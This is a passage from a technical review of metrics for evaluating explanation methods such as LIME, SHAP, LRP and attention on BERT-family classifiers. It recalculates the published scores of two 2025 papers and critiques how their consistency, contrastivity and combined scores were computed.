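| LRP | 0.942 | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.934 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| SHAP | 0.900 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.978 |
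| Integrated Gradients | 0.880 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.959 | −0.968 | −0.970 | −0.970 | −0.975 |

Tweets, higher is better:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (AMV) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| LRP | 0.856 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.843 | 0.896 | 0.923 | 0.956 |
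| SHAP | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.836 | 0.865 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.860 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.826 | −0.856 | −0.872 | −0.899 | −0.933 |

The tables in both papers have 0.09324 for SHAP with DeBERTa-xlarge on tweets. This is evidently a misprint, because the text of the January paper gives 0.9324.

### Why attention scores 0.9999

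If attention visualisation averages the attention weights in the same way as the metric, the explanation distance and the attention distance are equal for every text, and the correlation is 1 by construction. This would be true of any two models, even untrained ones with random predictions. The ten scores of 0.9999 therefore provide no evidence about attention as an explanation. They could fall just short of 1 because of rounding or a small difference in the calculation, such as whether special tokens count.

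In the January paper, Mersha and colleagues take 0.9999 to mean that attention gives identical explanations across all texts and models. But if they were identical, every distance would be 0, leaving no ranking to correlate.

The other methods score well if their explanations differ more between models whose attention differs more. But attention is a disputed measure of reasoning, and this test can penalize a faithful method. Suppose two models differ mainly in how much attention they give a token that contributes almost nothing in either model because its value vector is close to zero. A faithful method gives the token a low score in both models, so its explanations differ little even though the attention distance is large.

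The March paper also presents the metric as a way to test whether attention reliably indicates similar reasoning. A single correlation can't test both attention and the explanation method, because testing either one requires assuming that the other is reliable.

A high value for LIME indicates only that its explanations of the two models differ more on texts where the models' attention differs more. The explanations could still be unfaithful, and retraining could change them completely, as with Method B. A low value may mean that the method missed real differences between the models, or that the models differ in ways that attention doesn't reflect. Sampling noise in LIME or SHAP would also lower the correlation.

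Alternatively, the two models may have been too similar for the ranking to mean much. Mersha and colleagues describe their models as randomly initialised, but they fine-tuned pre-trained models, so presumably only the added output layer started from random values. Everything else, including the attention layers, would have started the same in both models.

### Text length and the negative scores for Grad-CAM

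LIME's 0.990 for DeBERTa-xlarge is suspiciously high. At that level, a text's positions in the two rankings typically differ by only about 4 percent of the list's length. LIME's sampling adds noise to every distance between two of its explanations, so for the rankings to match this closely, something must separate the texts very strongly.

Text length alone could make the two rankings agree if Mersha and colleagues used Euclidean distance, because both rankings would put short texts at the top. Suppose two models' attention to each word always differs by half the average weight. In a 25-word text, the average weight is 0.04, so each word differs by 0.02 and the Euclidean distance is 0.02 × √25 = 0.10. In a 400-word text, the average weight is 0.0025 and the distance is 0.025, a quarter as large, even though the models disagree to the same relative degree. SHAP scores also add up to a total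 that doesn't grow with the text, so their distances would tend to shrink as well.

The same effect could explain Grad-CAM's strange results. Software often rescales Grad-CAM scores so that the highest is 1, whatever the length of the input. If two models' scores differ by 0.1 per word, the distance is 0.5 for 25 words and 2.0 for 400. This distance grows with length while the attention distance shrinks, so the correlation between them is negative. A simpler possibility is a reversed sign. Cosine similarity is high when two explanations are alike, so treating it as a distance would turn a correlation of 0.97 into −0.97.

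A correlation of −0.97 means that Grad-CAM's distances have a nearly perfect inverse relationship with the attention distances, which needs a systematic explanation. Mersha and colleagues interpret Grad-CAM's scores as a sign of variability and instability, but an erratic method would score near 0.

All the methods except attention have stronger correlations, positive or negative, on film reviews than on tweets. Length might also explain this, because random differences between individual words average out in a long text. Repeating the test with random word scores would be an easy way to check. These scores contain no information about either model, so any correlation they produced would have to come from something like length.

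### The 2020 version with untrained models

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the metric in 2020 as "rationale consistency". One important difference in their version is that they compare activations, the numbers that a model's neurons output, averaged over layers and neurons. None of their explanation methods uses these averages as word scores, so no method is certain to score 1. The measure is crude because two models can compute very different things and still have similar average activations.

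They also add models with random weights, so that some pairs of models differ widely. If all the attention or activation distances lie between 0.10 and 0.12, a little noise is enough to change their order, but it can't move a pair with a distance of 0.50 in among them. The untrained models also make it possible to detect a method that barely depends on the model, such as looking words up in a dictionary of positive words, because its explanations stay the same even when the model has learned nothing.

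This helps only if the correlation includes several pairs of models at once. Atanasova and colleagues write their formula for a single pair, but their p-values suggest that they pooled pairs. One of their film-review correlations is −0.083 with a p-value of 0.00042. A correlation that weak needs about 1,800 observations to reach that p-value, and the test set has only 199 reviews.

Pooling trained and untrained pairs makes part of the test easy. If half the pairs are similar and the other half very different, a method that tells the two halves apart scores about 0.75 on average, even if it orders the pairs within each half at random. The published tables don't separate trained from untrained pairs, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from distinguishing the two groups.

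| Method | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, film reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.004 | −0.035 | 0.003 | 0.426 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.310 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.519 | 0.269 | 0.110 | 0.584 |
| Occlusion | 0.215 | 0.341 | 0.255 | 0.528 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.311 | 0.397 | 0.292 | 0.585 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | −0.102 | 0.426 | −0.010 | 0.331 |

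The random baseline is close to 0 for BERT, as it should be, but reaches 0.426 for the CNN on film reviews. The distance between two sets of random scores can't depend on what a text says, so text length is the likely cause. LIME's 0.584 for the same CNN and reviews is therefore only 0.16 above the baseline, and Input×Gradient with the mean is below it.

In the 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues, LIME has the highest score for BERT on e-SNLI, but on tweets it falls behind sampled Shapley values, occlusion and most of the gradient methods. They had expected LIME to do well because it fits a formula to the model's own outputs. In the 2025 papers, LIME scores 0.843 for BERT-base on tweets, against 0.110 in the 2020 study. The studies use different models and don't measure internal differences the same way, so the scores needn't match. Still, no method in the 2020 study scored above 0.52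 for BERT on any dataset, while most of the 2025 scores are above 0.85 and have no baseline.

A second form of the metric, "dataset consistency", uses one model and compares pairs of texts. If the model's activations are similar for two texts, the explanations should be similar too. Atanasova and colleagues took the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and another 2,000 from the remaining pairs, so the sample contained both similar and dissimilar texts.

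LIME did best for BERT on two of the three datasets and came close on the third, with 0.372 on e-SNLI, 0.236 on film reviews and 0.413 on tweets. Random scores reached 0.047, 0.127 and 0.121. On film reviews, every method except LIME was below the random baseline. For the CNN on the same reviews, LIME scored 0.400 and sampled Shapley values −0.428, although both methods work by removing words. The comparison is difficult partly because it subtracts one text's scores from another's, and the fifth word of one review has no natural counterpart in a different review.

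### How much explanations change between seeds

These correlations don't measure how much the explanations of two retrained models differ. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder model, to separate news from opinion in a collection of 10,000 press articles. They compared only models whose accuracy didn't differ significantly, and only on articles that all of those models labelled the same way. The LRP explanations still varied from seed to seed.

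The models' performance gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations, but they can all be correct, because different models can reach the same label in different ways. This doesn't violate the axiom of implementation invariance, which applies only to models that agree on every possible input, while these models agree only on some. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe the whole distribution of explanations, for example with a box plot of each word's scores, instead of relying on a single trained model.

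The width of that distribution depends on what the model has to learn. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per setting and again used LRP. For each text, they correlated every model's word scores with the average scores of the other models. In their simplest task, the two classes of ten-word sentences differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". The correlation was close to 1, and only the name received a high score. Shuffling the words in the sentences lowered the correlation slightly.

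They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. LRP can't give a score to a word that isn't there, and the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. That figure compares each model with an average over many models. If all pairs of models agree equally well, it is roughly the square root of the correlation between two models, so any two would correlate at only about 0.5. The models classified every test sentence correctly, so the disagreement did not come from poor training.

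Real texts showed a similar pattern. Explanations were more stable for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts, which a model can tell apart by vocabulary, than for French news and opinion articles. Accuracy was 99.8 percent on the abstracts and about 96 percent on the articles. Loncour and colleagues found that the task affected stability more than the class or word order did, though they caution that the texts also differed in length and language.

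Explanations show patterns that depend on the random seed even when there is nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. They used ten seeds per model and six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and recorded where in the sequence the top-scoring token appeared. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the distribution of these positions differed between seeds by more than it would have if the methods had picked tokens at random, although the differences were small. Some of the variation in explanations between retrained models may therefore reflect arbitrary biases from training or pre-training. Kamp and colleagues compared distributions over a whole test set, so their result doesn't show how much the explanation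 of a single text changes.

For methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, a fair comparison also has to separate the effect of retraining from the method's own noise. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) does this with data from four online courses, using five models trained from different seeds and five runs of the explanation method. The importance scores varied much more between models than between runs. The study didn't use text data, and the result could be different for Kernel SHAP with few samples.

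Training hundreds of models to explain one prediction is rarely practical. Bogaert and colleagues also tried logistic regression on linguistic features of the articles. Training it always produces the same model, so the explanation for a given article never changes, but logistic regression was slightly less accurate than CamemBERT.

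## Contrastivity: whether the explanation differs between classes

An explanation of why a classifier labelled a review "positive" should differ from an explanation of what counted towards "negative". If a method highlights the same words in both, a reader can't tell why the model chose one label over the other. Contrastivity measures this difference for one model and one text. Mersha and colleagues compute it as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the word scores for the two classes, where a higher value is better.

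LRP has the highest contrastivity scores in both 2025 papers. But KL divergence applies only to probability distributions, and most methods also produce negative attribution scores. Neither paper explains how the researchers converted these scores into probability distributions, and that choice alone can change the result from zero to infinity.

### Calculating the KL divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

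P(i) is word i's share of the importance in the explanation for one class, and Q(i) is its share in the explanation for the other. Suppose a review reads "Fantastic, delightful, slow". The three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "positive" and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for "negative". With natural logarithms, the terms are 0.66, 0 and −0.16, which sum to a divergence of 0.50. Identical explanations would have a divergence of 0.

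The formula requires the values in each distribution to be non-negative and sum to 1. Q(i) must also be positive for every word where P(i) is positive, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. A common way to avoid zeros is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every value.

The result also depends on the order of the classes. Swapping P and Q in the example changes it from 0.50 to 0.58. Using base-2 logarithms multiplies every result by 1.44. The papers specify neither the order nor the base. In the January paper, Mersha and colleagues treat values closer to 1 as better, but KL divergence has no upper limit.

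### What to do with negative scores

Mersha and colleagues want positive scores to indicate the target label and negative scores to indicate the opposite class. Their sample images colour words as positive or negative for LIME and SHAP. Probabilities can't be negative, so they must have removed the signs somehow before applying the formula.

This matters most with two classes, where LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each word opposite scores when they explain probabilities. If "fantastic", "delightful" and "slow" score 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for "positive", they score −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 for "negative". Three reasonable conversions give three very different results:

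| Conversion | Shares for "positive" | Shares for "negative" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 |
| Positive scores only | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Infinite |
| Softmax | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.46 | 0.16 |

Using absolute values would also penalize a faithful explanation of the Dana Whitlock review. Her name pushes the classifier towards "positive" and just as strongly away from "negative", so it dominates the explanations for both classes and the divergence between them is 0.

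Smoothing makes the second result finite, but its value depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding 0.01 to each score before dividing by the total gives 1.85, and adding 0.0001 gives 6.27. The softmax result depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten raises it from 0.16 to 6.67, although the relative importance of the words stays the same.

If Mersha and colleagues had explained probabilities and used absolute values, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would all have scored 0 on the two-class film reviews, but none did. Each word's scores for the two classes would have differed only in sign. They probably didn't apply a softmax over whole reviews for LIME either. If one word in a 200-word review scores 0.6 and the rest score 0, the divergence is only 0.005, while LIME's lowest result is 0.58. They may have rescaled the scores, kept only the top words or explained logits,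 for which the two classes' word scores don't have to mirror each other.

### The 2025 results

The rows come from the same papers as in the earlier tables.

Film reviews (IMDB), higher is better:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
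| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Attention (AMV) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Tweets, higher is better:

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
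| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Attention (AMV) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

LRP leads in every column except the two for BERT-base. It is the only method that scores higher for DeBERTa-xlarge than for TinyBERT. Mersha and colleagues conclude that LRP is particularly good at finding contrasting features in complex models, and that the other methods get worse at it as models grow.

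A method that ignored the model and drew every word's score at random between 0 and 1, separately for each class, would have an expected divergence of about 0.5 on a long text, using natural logarithms. Against this baseline, SHAP's 0.54 for DeBERTa-xlarge would be barely above chance, and Integrated Gradients' 0.39 would be below it. The baseline depends on how the random scores are distributed, but any method can raise its contrastivity by adding noise.

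The tweets have three labels, so an explanation of "positive" could differ a lot from one of "negative" and only a little from one of "neutral". The papers don't specify which pairs of classes the researchers compared, or whether they averaged over all the pairs.

### Why attention doesn't score zero

Attention weights don't depend on the class being explained, so a text's explanations for two different classes are identical and their divergence should be exactly 0. Attention has the lowest scores in both tables, as expected, but they range from 0.04 to 0.18, not 0.

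One possible reason is that Mersha and colleagues compared different texts. They describe comparing "explanations for different class predictions", which could mean explaining some reviews that the model labelled positive and others it labelled negative. However, their formula sums over the words of a single text. If they used different texts, every method's score would reflect differences in wording as well as differences between classes.

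The software could also have introduced the difference. Dropout randomly switches off some of a model's connections during training. If it stayed on afterwards, two runs on the same text would give slightly different attention weights. Or AMV may have included a class-specific quantity, such as a gradient, though neither paper mentions one. Whatever the cause, it may have affected the other methods' scores too.

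### Does LRP distinguish classes or just vary more?

LRP also has the least stable scores in the robustness test, and its instability and contrastivity both rise from BERT-base to DeBERTa-xlarge. A method whose scores change a lot for any reason could appear to distinguish classes well. If Mersha and colleagues applied a softmax to the scores, large scores alone would raise the result. LRP's scores may be large because it usually starts from a logit, which can be much larger than a probability.

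The Integrated Gradients results are evidence against a simple link between how much a method's scores move and its contrastivity. Its scores also moved about twice as much for DeBERTa-xlarge as for TinyBERT on film reviews, but its contrastivity was half as high. A better test would be to explain the same class twice, once for the original text and once after a trivial edit. If changing "was" to "is" produced a divergence of 0.9 for LRP, its divergence of 0.94 between classes would be very weak evidence that its explanations depend on the class.

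Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used LRP on image classifiers to explain the three most probable classes for each picture, then ten randomly selected classes, and found the explanations almost identical. They argue that relevance can only flow back through neurons that were active for that picture, and these are the same for every class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that explanations of image classifiers from LRP and several related methods did not depend on the parameters in the network's later layers, the last of which separates one class from another.

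These findings may not apply to LRP on BERT, because Gu and colleagues mostly used a rule that considers only positive weights, whereas the ε-rule keeps negative contributions. Still, the findings make LRP's lead in the 2025 papers surprising enough to need a control.

Gu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, contrastive LRP. It computes one explanation R for the target class and a second, R_dual, for all the other classes together, and keeps only what the first has in excess:

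R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Their own tests favoured this version over ordinary LRP, but later work found problems with it. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) works through a small network in which the subtraction assigns the relevance to the wrong input. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), contrastive LRP removes too much and can even erase the whole object that the classifier recognized. An explanation can therefore become less faithful as it becomes more contrastive.

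### Explaining one output instead of another

Contrastivity compares two finished explanations. A researcher can instead ask directly why the model chose one output rather than a specific alternative. With two-class probabilities, this adds no information, because subtracting the scores for the "negative" class from those for the "positive" class only doubles the "positive" scores. The question is more useful for text generators, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

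Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to give the top score to "from", since a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it. That doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Yin and Neubig therefore score each word by how much deleting it lowers the output for "barking", minus how much it lowers the output for "crying". With invented logits:

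| Deleted word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| dog | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

Yin and Neubig explain why a language model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" rather than another verb. When the alternative is "crying", "dog" is the top word, and "from" has little influence because it supports both verbs. When the alternative is "walking", the explanation points to "stop". They also adapted two gradient methods, including Input×Gradient, by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two verbs.

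To test these explanations, they used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is why the last word is "themselves" and not "herself", so it should get a high score. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. Contrastive explanations matched the grammatical evidence better overall than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. But the test assumes that the models rely on the same word a grammarian would, so it doesn't directly measure faithfulness.

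Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. The more probable word was the true next word in half the examples.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Input×Gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive Input×Gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
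| Word deletion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive word deletion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions improved accuracy significantly, after allowing for differences between participants and word pairs. The gains are only about 1.5 percentage points, and each row is based on roughly 800 guesses, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. The students also did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful. For word deletion, the share of explanations the students called useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did.

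Later work extended the approach to methods that divide a logit among the words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) takes each word's contribution to the chosen word's logit and subtracts its contribution to the alternative's logit, and tests this on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) apply LRP and AttnLRP to the difference between the logits of two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. They use real sentences instead of templates and measure, among other things, how much of the positive relevance falls on the verb's subject.

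### Contrastive explanations of real errors

Grammar tests use short sentences, and the reason for the right answer is known. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to a correct answer, then explained the difference between the two logits. In one case, a user asks for a travel plan without commas and the 0.6-billion-parameter model writes a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against that choice, but it gets the expected negative score in the 4-billion-parameter model and not in the smaller one.

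Only about 196 of the 926 failures (21 percent) had a suitable pair of tokens. The rest were excluded most often because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. The results therefore cover mistakes that depend on one token, and may not apply to errors that build up over several steps.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
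| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent, with prompts of about 12,000 tokens | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues judged the word scores sufficient to explain the error in most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Typically, the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and chose the digit 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt caused that error, which presumably happened in the calculation.

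These manual judgements depend on the researchers' own view of which words should matter, so they have the same weakness as human-reasoning agreement. Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring tokens, and masking about two was enough, on average, to change the model's wrong prediction. This is better evidence that the scores identify words the model used.

They also explained the same instruction-following errors in larger Qwen3 models, where the scores for the wrong token became more negative overall. They see this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. The result is partly arithmetic, though, because AttnLRP's scores add up roughly to the logit difference, which has to become negative once a model prefers the correct token. The breakdown by part of the prompt is more informative, since it shows that the instruction counted against the error in the larger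 models but not in the smallest.

Every contrastive explanation depends on the chosen alternative. Tan and colleagues tested this on 12 failures by trying three other alternatives for each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

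## The combined score and the patterns across models and datasets

Mersha and colleagues reduce the four metrics to one number per method, the combined weighted-metrics score (CWS):

CWS = 0.25 × HA + 0.25 × (1 − R) + 0.25 × Cn + 0.25 × Ct

HA is human-reasoning agreement, R is robustness, Cn is consistency and Ct is contrastivity. The formula uses 1 − R because a low mean average difference is good. Users can change the weights as long as they add up to 1. For LIME with DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, the formula gives (0.9685 + 0.9908 + 0.9895 + 0.5766) / 4 = 0.881.

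In the March paper, LIME has the highest combined score in nine of the ten columns, and SHAP has the highest for BERT-base on tweets. Averaged over all ten columns, the published scores are highest for LIME, followed by SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and attention. But most of the published combined scores don't follow from the formula.

### Recalculating the scores

The metric tables in the same papers contain all the inputs to the formula. Applying the formula to them reproduces 13 of the 50 combined scores in the March paper and 15 of the 60 in the January paper, allowing for rounding. The rows that the two papers share contain the same errors. The recalculated values below use 0.9324 for SHAP's misprinted consistency score.

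| Method | DeBERTa-xlarge, film reviews: published | Recalculated | Mean of ten columns: published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| SHAP | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| LRP | 0.681 | 0.553 | 0.685 | 0.637 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.706 | 0.597 | 0.674 | 0.608 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.744 | 0.571 | 0.728 | 0.594 |
| Attention (AMV) | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
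| Grad-CAM | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.598 | 0.238 |

Some of the errors look like copying mistakes. LIME's published score for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, 0.861, is the correct score for tweets. Attention's correct film-review score for DeBERTa-xlarge, 0.524, appears under BERT-base. SHAP's first four scores for film reviews match those for tweets to four decimal places, although its results on the individual metrics differ.

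The scores for Integrated Gradients are all 0.03 to 0.19 higher than the formula allows, and copying doesn't explain the difference. With DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, even a perfect robustness score would bring the method's average to only 0.681, below the published 0.744.

Grad-CAM's scores depend on whether its negative consistency values keep their minus sign. The published score of 0.662 for TinyBERT on film reviews follows from the formula only if the consistency of −0.959 is entered as +0.959. The correct score, 0.182, appears in the tweets column instead. Mersha and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's performance as varying greatly across models, but that variation comes from two low scores; the other eight lie between 0.66 and 0.73. When the formula is applied correctly, all ten scores lie between 0.17 and 0.29. If the negative correlations result from a reversed sign, the mean would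 be 0.70 and Grad-CAM would move from last place to third.

After the recalculation, LIME is still first in the same nine columns, and SHAP is still first for BERT-base on tweets. But Integrated Gradients, which beats SHAP in four columns of the published scores, no longer beats it in any, and it also falls behind LRP on average. This undermines the March paper's conclusion that Integrated Gradients has balanced performance across all the metrics.

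### What the average hides

For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, robustness and consistency contribute 0.498 of attention's 0.524 points. Both metrics favour attention by construction, robustness because attention weights are tiny in long texts and consistency because the metric uses attention weights. Mersha and colleagues rely on these two metrics when they recommend attention for applications that need stability and reliability above all.

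Consistency has a quarter of the weight but almost no effect on the order of the five methods in that column. Their consistency scores are all between 0.963 and 1, so the metric adds about a quarter of a point to each method's combined score and separates the methods by at most 0.009. The other three metrics have ranges of about 0.9, so they determine the ranking.

LIME leads SHAP, the method with the closest score, by 0.139 in the same column. Human-reasoning agreement, which measures plausibility, contributes 0.077 of that lead, and robustness, which depends on the units of the word scores, contributes 0.051. Together they account for almost all of it.

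The units of a method's word scores can have a large effect on its combined score. Dividing all of LRP's word scores by ten would raise its combined score from 0.553 to 0.758, ahead of SHAP's, without changing agreement or consistency. Contrastivity wouldn't change either if it were calculated from each word's share of the total.

The ranking also depends on the weights. A user who cares most about stability might give robustness and consistency 0.4 each and the other two metrics 0.1 each. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, attention would then rise from last to third among the March paper's five methods, scoring 0.807 to SHAP's 0.826. LIME is harder to overtake. If the other three metrics are weighted equally, LRP passes it only when contrastivity gets more than about 61 percent of the total weight. None of the four metrics tests faithfulness, so the combined score doesn't either, whatever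 the weights.

### Larger models and longer texts

The table shows how each method's results change from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. For each method, each of the four metrics changes in the same direction on film reviews as on tweets. The last two columns use the recalculated combined scores, and "little change" means a change of less than 0.02.

| Method | Agreement | Robustness | Consistency | Contrastivity | Combined score | Higher combined score on |
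|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Better | Worse | Better | Worse | Little change on film reviews, better on tweets | Film reviews |
| SHAP | Better | Worse | Better | Worse | Little change | Tweets |
| Integrated Gradients | Better | Worse | Better | Worse | Worse | Tweets, except DeBERTa-xlarge |
| Input×Gradient | Better | Worse | Better | Worse | Worse | Mixed |
| Grad-CAM | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse | Better on film reviews, worse on tweets | Mixed |
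| LRP | Worse | Worse | Better | Better | Worse | Tweets |
| Attention (AMV) | Worse | Worse | No change | Worse | Worse | Tweets |

For two of the gradient methods, the published combined scores rise with the larger model, while the scores recalculated with the formula fall. On tweets, the published score for Integrated Gradients rises from 0.691 with TinyBERT to 0.753 with DeBERTa-xlarge, but the recalculated score falls from 0.661 to 0.563. For Input×Gradient on film reviews, the published score rises from 0.663 to 0.706, while the recalculated one falls to 0.597. A reader choosing a method for a large model could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the published figures.

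Some of the trends look too regular to be noise. SHAP's agreement with people rises from each model to the next on both collections, and five scores in random order would rise this way only one time in 120. Other trends are less regular. LRP's combined score on film reviews falls mostly between TinyBERT and BERT-base, from 0.759 to 0.569, and the three larger models all score between 0.54 and 0.56.

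Even a regular trend need not be caused by size, because the five models differ in other ways:

- TinyBERT learned by imitating a larger BERT model, a process called distillation.
- XLM-R learned from text in about 100 languages and uses a different tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. It has over 200 million more parameters than BERT-large, but both have 24 layers of the same width. Nearly all the extra parameters are for its larger vocabulary.
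- DeBERTa calculates attention differently, with separate numbers for a token's content and its position.

BERT-base and BERT-large are the only pair with the same family, tokeniser and pre-training data. The directions for all four metrics in the table also hold between them, which is some support for an effect of size. But this is a single comparison, and LIME's agreement scores for BERT-base are unusually low. Mersha and colleagues give no intervals over repeated training runs, so the gap between the two models could partly reflect chance variation in training.

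The effect of text length is also hard to isolate. For every model, LIME has a higher combined score on film reviews than on tweets, while SHAP, LRP and attention score higher on tweets. But the reviews have two labels and the tweets have three, and the experts ranked the words of each collection separately. Several of the metrics also change with length for purely arithmetical reasons. A better test would shorten the same reviews step by step and recalculate the scores each time, both for the explanation methods and for a random explanation.

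In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues also found the weakest overall results on film reviews for BERT and the LSTM, which they suggest is due to the length of the reviews. They suspect that explanation methods work less well on large, complex architectures, since the methods did best on their simple CNN for two of the three datasets. The 2025 papers report better agreement and consistency for LIME in larger models, but the 2020 study compared different architectures, not transformers of different sizes.

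### Why the 2020 study favoured gradient methods

Atanasova and colleagues also averaged several metrics but reached a different conclusion, that gradient-based methods performed best. They compared methods on five properties: agreement with human rationales, faithfulness, two forms of consistency, and "confidence indication", which is whether a reader could tell from the word scores how confident the model was. To test confidence indication, they took the difference between each text's word scores for the predicted class and for the other classes, then used logistic regression to estimate the model's confidence from that difference. For BERT on film reviews, the average error was 0.071 with sampled Shapley values and 0.130 with random scores.

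They rescaled each property to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging. These are some of the averages for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
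| Input×Gradient, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |

LIME leads on e-SNLI, but a gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, and LIME in the other two.

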